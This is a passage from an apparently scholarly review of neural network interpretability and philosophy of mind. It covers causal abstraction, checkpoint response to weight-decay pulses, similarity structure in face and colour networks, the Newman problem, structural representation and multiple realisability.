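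Sutter and colleagues also checked whether training can find such maps. On the task with the two pairs, a nonlinear $\phi$ reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights. They then gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", for which the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear $\phi$ fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer $\phi$ achieved near-perfect accuracy throughout the model's training.

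In practice, one algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50 per cent even with the nonlinear $\phi$. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the size of their map.

The result matters for any claim that two networks run the same algorithm. If $\phi$ is unrestricted, a network that uses the Pizza method for modular addition would also count as using the Clock method. Several restrictions make such claims informative again.

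The most common way to keep the map from doing the computing itself is to limit its form in advance. The accuracy of linear maps in the largest model rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would expect if the maps were detecting the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even linear maps can do some of the computing. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, so a linear map would miss an algorithm stored another way.

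A second restriction is that the map must work on inputs unlike those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in the fitting data. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation is the main reason to limit the map, since people usually attribute an algorithm to a system to predict what it will do in new cases. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to locate a model's intermediate results and could then predict its behaviour on variants of a task, such as one that gives a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

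Another check is to use the same kind of map to fit the algorithm to an untrained network. If it fits equally well there, its success on a trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues don't offer a general rule for how complex a map may be and recommend deciding case by case.

### Perturbing training instead of activations

Networks can also differ in how they respond to further training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested whether measurements of a network's internals reveal this response. The study uses one design, a one-layer Transformer that learns addition modulo 97. Starting from a saved checkpoint, Truong applied a pulse of weight decay, tripling the penalty for 200 steps, then restored it and continued training. A control copy trained on the same batches without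 the pulse. The response is the difference between the two copies' losses on unseen additions, on a logarithmic scale, 500 steps after the checkpoint.

Truong first asked whether the response is a stable property of a checkpoint. For 114 checkpoints from 20 new runs, he repeated the experiment three times with different batches and compared the variation between checkpoints with the variation between repeats:

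$$\rho=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{checkpoint}}+\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}=\frac{0.1334}{0.1334+0.0095}\approx 0.934$$

A value of 1 would mean that repeats always agree. The 95 per cent interval was 0.894 to 0.967. The value of $\rho$ fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000 steps, because differences between repeats accumulate as training continues.

Truong then computed fifteen descriptors of each checkpoint, covering its weights, its representations and the state of the training procedure. Within a run, these descriptors helped predict the response beyond what the losses and the size of the weights predicted. The predictions had a correlation of between 0.33 and 0.46 with the actual response in runs left out of the fitting.

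The descriptors failed when used to match checkpoints across runs. For each checkpoint, Truong looked for the most similar checkpoint in a run with a different seed and a different weight-decay setting. If the descriptors captured the relevant state, the matched pairs should respond alike. Adding the descriptors to a match on weight size and losses reduced the average difference in response by 16.1 per cent. The placebo kept the part of each descriptor that follows from weight size and losses, and shuffled the rest between runs. Its median reduction was 12.9 per cent, and 30 of the 100 shuffles did as well as the real descriptors or better.

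Measurements can contain information about a response without placing cases with similar responses near each other. Suppose three checkpoints have the descriptors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (20, 0), and each checkpoint's response equals the second number in its descriptor. A decoder can recover the response exactly. But the first checkpoint's nearest neighbour is the second, which has a different response. The third checkpoint has the same response as the first and is 20 units away from it.

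The placebo test was not very sensitive. When Truong added an artificial signal to the descriptors, the test detected it reliably only at about 7.7 times the strength of the matching component in the real descriptors, so it could have missed a weaker shared structure. The descriptor analysis also reused data that had helped shape its design, and it covered only one kind of pulse at one horizon. Truong suggests describing each checkpoint by its responses to several different perturbations and testing whether these predict its response to another, but has not yet tried this.

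## What a recurring structure shows about content and computation

An intervention can show that two networks rely on the same relational structure, but this does not settle whether their internal states have the same content, meaning that they are about the same things. Philosophers debated this question in the 1990s, when the networks under discussion were tiny, and their arguments limit what can be concluded from a recurring structure.

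### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. In his early version, each axis stood for a feature, and two states had the same content if they had the same value on every axis. A colour, for example, could be a point in a space with three axes, each recording the strength of light in one range of wavelengths.

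Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 and 1996 that this account cannot determine when two different networks share a concept. Two people can have the same thought although no two brains have the same connections. To compare positions in two activation spaces, one must first match their axes, which requires knowing what each neuron represents. If the layers have different numbers of neurons, some axes have no counterpart.

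Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, traces how Churchland's view changed. By 1998 he held that content depends on where an activation vector lies relative to the others. He took the average vector of each category as its prototype and joined the prototypes with straight lines, forming a solid figure whose shape doesn't depend on the axes. In his example, two networks sort faces into four families, so each figure has four corners. Churchland expected that one figure would generally fit onto the other in only one way, so the corners could be matched without knowing in advance which family each stood for.

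He also suggested a score for the fit,

$$1-\text{average}\left(\frac{|d-d'|}{d+d'}\right)$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are the lengths of the same edge in the two networks. This score depends on size, since two figures of identical shape get only 0.67 if one is twice as large as the other. For evidence Churchland turned instead to Laakso and Cottrell's correlations between distances, which ignore uniform scaling and were high for colour networks with different seeds and hidden-layer sizes.

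Those correlations refute the claim that different networks cannot be compared, but they don't establish whether what is compared is content. Laakso and Cottrell gave the networks the same colour samples, so they already knew which points in the two networks to compare. Garzón objected in 2003 that this condition is unrealistic, because people acquire the same concepts from different examples. Comparing prototypes avoids part of this problem, since two networks could form a prototype for dogs from photographs of different dogs.

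### Faces and colours

Townsend trained several hundred small networks to see how far such structures recur. One group learned to recognise either ten people from eight photographs each or fifteen people from eleven each. Another learned to sort colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation, using the Munsell system, which arranges colours to match human judgements. For each pair of networks, Townsend correlated the distances between all inputs, then between prototypes, then between inputs of the same category. The table gives the average correlations, with the colour results taken from the smaller of two datasets.

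| Task and hidden neurons | All inputs | Prototypes | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, 5 to 25 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fifteen people, 5 to 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Ten people, 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Fifteen people, 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Five hues, 2 to 25 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Eight lightness levels, 2 to 25 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Seven saturation levels, 5 to 25 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

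The small face networks correlate highly in the column for all inputs, mainly because they share the same categories. They have almost nothing in common in how they arrange people, that is, in which people lie near which. The networks with 80 hidden neurons did agree on the arrangement, but some of that agreement may come from the photographs themselves, because a wider layer can keep more of the geometry of its inputs. Townsend also doubts that the arrangement matches human impressions of who looks like whom.

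The colour networks agreed with one another at every size. Networks trained for different tasks on the same samples correlated at only 0.07 to 0.57, so they did not simply copy their inputs. Townsend then compared the colour networks' prototypes with the Munsell system, placing the hues at equal distances around a circle and the levels of lightness and saturation along lines, and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. A good part of this match probably comes from the light spectra, since the averages of the raw inputs in each category correlated with the networks' prototypes at 0.76 to 0.88.

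A comparison between networks trained on five hues and networks trained on ten, with a finer encoding of the spectra, partly answers Garzón's objection. The prototypes of the five shared hues correlated at 0.90. But the comparison used the same set of colour chips for both groups, so it doesn't show that networks with no examples in common would agree.

### What the distances leave open

Churchland expected the prototypes to fit together in only one way, but these colours do not. Ten relabellings of the five hues on their circle preserve every distance, so the hues have the same symmetry problem as the numbers on a clock.

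Lightness is hardly better. The levels in the data were 2.5, 3, 4 and so on up to 9. If someone reversed the labels, so that the darkest category had the name of the lightest, the distances would still correlate with the correct ones at 0.98. The networks' prototypes correlated less strongly with the correctly labelled scale, at 0.95 in one dataset and 0.97 in the other.

Less regular structures are easier to match. In 2012 work that Townsend describes, Raizada and Conolly matched eight categories of stimuli across brain scans of six people using only the similarities between the categories. They tried every possible labelling and got 44 of 48 right. As in Lässig's experiment with digit classifiers, the category names came from labelled data, here the other people's.

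Some theories of content don't use distances. Nicholas Shea proposed in 2007 that content belongs to clusters of activation vectors, and that a cluster's content is the class of inputs most strongly associated with it. Azhar (2016) also defines content by associated inputs, but assigns it to the region of activation space that leads to a particular output. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, who supervised Townsend's thesis, hold instead that content depends on a resemblance between the arrangement of activation vectors and the arrangement of the things they represent.

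These theories disagree about the small face networks. Under Shea's account, the networks all represent the same people, because each has one cluster per person. If content depends on how the clusters are arranged, the networks represent those people differently, even though they recognise them about equally well. Shea's account fits these networks better. Townsend argues that the colour networks support a resemblance theory, because a theory based on clusters doesn't explain why the order of the hues recurs. But similar spectra could explain the recurring order even if the order has nothing to do with content.

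### The Newman problem

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we know only the structure of the external world. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (Kleiner, 2024) sets out the theorem behind the reply. For any structure $W$ and any collection $C$ with as many members as $W$ has elements, some relation on $C$ has exactly the structure of $W$.

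The proof is short because a relation, in mathematics, is only a list of ordered groups of items. We can pair the members of $C$ with the elements of $W$ in any order, then copy $W$'s list over to $C$. So claiming that *some* relation among certain things has the structure $W$ amounts to claiming only that there are enough of them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and gives four animals these activation vectors.

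| Animal | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 0 | 1 |
| Robin | 4 | 0 |
| Trout | 4 | 1 |

The vectors for canary, robin, salmon and trout can be divided into pairs in three ways. For each division, some relation joins the two vectors in each pair and no others, and each division even has a simple rule. A researcher who claims that the layer contains the distinction between birds and fish, because some relation joins only canary to robin and salmon to trout, is therefore right, but the same is true of the other two divisions.

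| Division | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|
| Canary with salmon, robin with trout | The vectors are less than 2 apart |
| Canary with robin, salmon with trout | The second neuron has the same activity |
| Canary with trout, salmon with robin | The vectors are more than 4.1 apart |

A version of the problem affects whole theories. A theory's Ramsey sentence replaces the names of its unobservable relations with the claim that there are some relations that fit the theory. This sentence is true whenever the theory's observable predictions are correct and there are the right number of unobservable things. A theory of a network's hidden states in this form would be true of any network with the right outputs and enough states, whatever happened inside it.

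Similarity matrices avoid the problem as long as they are only used to compare networks, because the researcher specifies the relation, such as Euclidean distance, before looking at the data. Two networks can then fail to share distances between prototypes, as the small face networks did. The problem returns when someone claims that the shared structure mirrors something in the world, because they can always find a match if they choose the relation in the world after seeing the activations. Townsend avoided this by taking the colour relations from the Munsell system.

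### Which relations count

One reply admits only natural relations, which mark real similarities, and excludes arbitrary lists. Kleiner attributes this reply to Rudolf Carnap and, more recently, David Chalmers, who concludes that any such account needs something beyond logic at its base. In the example, this restriction still leaves two serious candidates. Distance groups the canary with the salmon, while the second neuron's activity groups it with the robin. The same colour chips are also naturally related in more than one way, by hue, lightness and saturation.

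Russell himself answered that we are directly acquainted with certain relations in space and time. Holger Lyre (2022) adapts this answer to the brain, arguing that the sense organs encode the spatial and temporal relations among what they detect. Such encoding may fix some relations for a network that receives video, but it helps little with Townsend's colour networks, whose inputs are lists of light intensities, or with relations such as kinship and price.

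Kleiner's answer changes what makes a structural claim true. It was designed for claims about conscious experience, where the items are qualities such as the look of red. The relation must appear in the mathematical description, and the experience must also have a real property that persists under every change that preserves the relation and disappears under every change that doesn't. Of the 24 possible reorderings of the four animals, 8 keep both pairs of the bird–fish division together. A real counterpart of the division would persist under those 8 and disappear under the other 16, but an arbitrary list has no such counterpart.

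This does defeat Newman's theorem, because the number of items doesn't guarantee that such a property exists. Kleiner presents it as a challenge to Chalmers's conclusion that something beyond logic is necessary. That is harder to accept, since a real property of experience seems to be something beyond logic. Kleiner also acknowledges a worry about how much of a structure its symmetries reveal. If four items have six different distances between them, the only reordering that preserves those distances is the one that leaves every item in place. This is true of every such arrangement, so reorderings of the whole set cannot distinguish one from another. Structures without symmetry are therefore the hardest to identify this way, although they are the easiest to match blindly. Telling them apart would require changes that involve only some of the items.

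One reply is to test causally which relation the network uses. Suppose the next layer multiplies the first neuron's activity by 0.01 and the second's by 10, adds the results, and answers "fish" if the total exceeds 5. Changing the canary's second activity from 0 to 1 changes the answer to "fish", while changing its first activity from 0 to 4 has no effect. The network therefore uses the division into birds and fish, although a similarity matrix would group the canary with the salmon.

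The causal reply is the most useful of these for networks, because experiments can settle it. It still doesn't determine what the states are about. The same two neurons with the same weights could receive signals from a different sensor and sort shirts from shoes. All the relations inside the network, and the way it uses them, would be unchanged. The difference would lie in what causes the activations and what people or machines do with the answers.

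### The same problem for computation

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract computer, because we can label the rock's successive physical states with the automaton's successive states. His argument is close to Newman's, but uses labels for states instead of lists of pairs. A common answer is that implementation also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. The rock's labels describe only one actual history, so we have no reason to expect the right next state if the input had been different.

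Geiger, Harding and Icard's account of computation as causal abstraction builds that answer into its tests, because an interchange intervention can put a network into combinations of states that no ordinary input produces. But Sutter and colleagues proved that these tests exclude almost nothing unless the translation between activations and computational steps is restricted. The restriction rules out arbitrary translations, as naturalness rules out arbitrary relations in the reply to Newman.

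### Similarity that a system exploits

Many philosophers of cognitive science now count an internal state as a structural representation if its similarity to something else helps the system do its job, as the layout of a map helps a traveller. Similarity alone isn't enough, since similarities are everywhere. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga distinguishes five definitions of increasing strictness.

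| What the definition requires in addition | Example that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| States correspond to things, and this helps explain success | A cricket's cell that is active when it detects a bat's ultrasound |
| The system also uses relations between states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| Some component responds to the relation itself | Neurons that fire together to mark features of one object |
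| The system performs varied mathematical operations on the states | Finding food by comparing a remembered view with the present one |
| It can do so without current input | A rat's map of its surroundings, used to plan a route |

We can test whether a system uses the relations among its internal states by checking whether it succeeds less when those relations match the relations in its subject matter less closely. Suppose a substance made the cricket's active cell fire 100 times as fast as the inactive one, where the ratio had been 50. The cricket would escape bats as well as before, as long as the cell still became active at the right moments, so its success doesn't depend on the ratio. The visual cortex is a less obvious case. Neighbouring cells there respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but if this layout only saves wiring, moving the cells while keeping their connections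 would do no harm. Artiga points out that those who claim neural networks mirror their subject matter still have to show that the networks use the mirrored relations.

The Clock method for modular addition seems to pass. If the points for 3 and 4 changed places on a 12-hour circle, a network that looked up answers in a stored table could still work, because it only needs each number to have its own point. The Clock adds angles, so it would now compute 10 plus 3 as 2 instead of 1. Its later layers also respond to the angle between the combined point and each possible answer, and they multiply and add. The method therefore appears to satisfy every definition in the table except the last.

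In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) instead hold that a state represents something only if its similarity to the target guides action and the system can detect errors, for instance by checking one source of information against another. They don't require the system to be able to use the state when the target is absent. On this view the Clock network probably represents nothing, unless adding up the scores from several frequencies counts as checking them against one another. So the same recurring, usable structure is a representation under one respectable definition but perhaps not under another.

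Representational similarity analysis detects a partial match between the way stimuli fall into types and the way brain activity does, and then between the activity of two brains or models. Mamak and Miłkowski regard the result as incomplete evidence of representation, because it doesn't show whether anything downstream uses the match. They recommend the method as a guide to where experimenters should look for mechanisms that use the match.

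Kohár has argued that similarity explains nothing here, since a system's success follows from the internal structure of its states. Mamak and Miłkowski reply that similarity relates two things and so cannot depend on one of them alone. Both sides have a point in the case of trained networks. One can calculate a network's output from its input and weights without mentioning anything outside the network, but explaining why those weights also work on new inputs requires mentioning how the inputs are related. Mamak and Miłkowski also treat the repeated appearance of meaningful clusters as evidence that content has causal power. That inference is weak, because networks can share clusters that they don't use.

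Artiga doubts that any of the five definitions picks out a special kind of representation. The looser ones include simple detectors, such as the cricket's cell. In the stricter ones, the explanation may come from the extra features, which can occur separately. Researchers studying networks therefore have reason to report each feature separately (whether the network uses a relation, whether a component responds to it, and whether that component works without input) rather than argue over the label.

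### Experience as a structure

Some researchers hope that relational structure can connect brain activity with conscious experience. Lyre's neurophenomenal structuralism assumes that the character of an experience depends on its relations to other experiences. What it is like to see orange, for example, would depend on orange being more similar to red than to blue. Fink, Kob and Lyre argued in 2021 that the neural basis of experience should then have a matching structure, which gives neuroscientists a way to test candidates for that basis.

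Kleiner distinguishes a version of such views in which structure is all we can know about the character of experience from one in which structure is all there is to that character. The Newman problem threatens both, since a claim that experience has a certain structure would reduce to a claim about the number of experienced qualities.

Kleiner argues that the threat is worse for non-human systems. When people discuss their own colour experience, they can point to a sample and say which similarity they mean. Nobody can do this with an animal that has no language, and Kleiner thinks that the words of language models don't help either, because the models don't use them as people do. For example, integrated information theory calculates a complex mathematical structure for any system in a given state and identifies it with the system's experience, but gives no guide to which part of the structure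 corresponds to which aspect of experience.

A high similarity score is not enough to apply a structural theory of experience to a neural network. Researchers would have to specify in advance which relation among activations should match which relation among experiences. The match would have to be exact enough to exclude rival assignments, and the hue circle does not meet this condition. The network would also have to use the relation, and researchers would need independent reason to think that it has experiences. Townsend's colour networks correlate with human colour judgements at up to 0.97, but they are classifiers with a single hidden layer, and the correlation gives no reason to suppose that they see anything.

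Lässig's work on ambiguity belongs to the same programme. An experience has a definite content, so if a brain state determines the experience by itself, the state cannot have several interpretations. Low ambiguity is therefore necessary for consciousness on this kind of theory. Lässig doesn't call it sufficient. Even a small digit classifier can reach the best possible ambiguity score without any of the other things a theory of consciousness might require.

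### Does recurrence count for or against multiple realisability?

Philosophers often infer from multiple realisability that psychology can ignore the brain, as a programmer can ignore hardware. McGrath and Russin point out that multiple realisability does imply that mental kinds are not identical with kinds of brain state, but not that studying the brain cannot help to discover the mental kinds. Similarly, someone who watched chess without knowing the rules could learn something from seeing that all the pieces in the front row have the same shape, even though they might differ in other sets.

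They find that opposite sides of the debate about neural networks and brains both mistakenly assume that multiple realisation would make the implementation irrelevant. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic processes that psychology already describes, and so could add little to psychology. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscience clearly informs psychology, and concluded that mental states are not multiply realised.

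Bechtel and Mundale also pointed out that neuroscientists classify brain areas partly by what they do, so animals with physically different brains may share the same brain states. McGrath and Russin reply that extending this to artificial networks would make "brain state" itself an abstract kind with many realisations. The same reply applies to recurring relational structure. If every network that recognises dogs had the same similarity matrix, one could identify the concept with that matrix and say that the concept has a single realisation. But the matrix itself would still have many realisations, in networks with different weights, neurons and widths.

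Recurrence can therefore count for or against multiple realisation, depending on the level at which one describes the networks. At the level of hidden activity, the XOR networks are a clear case of multiple realisation. A structure that recurred in all of them would be evidence against multiple realisation at its own level, but the networks would still differ at lower levels. Most comparisons also involve networks with similar designs, data and training, so agreement among them is a poor guide to brains or to very different machines. McGrath and Russin describe deep networks as the most plausible artificial realisations of human abilities so far, but say that demonstrating a specific case would take more detailed work.

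Interpretability researchers face a practical version of this problem. If many patterns of activity can represent the same concept, a probe or an intervention built on one pattern may miss the others. For example, a probe that learned from the type 2 XOR networks to treat two silent neurons as meaning matching signs would be wrong on all four inputs in the type 5 networks.
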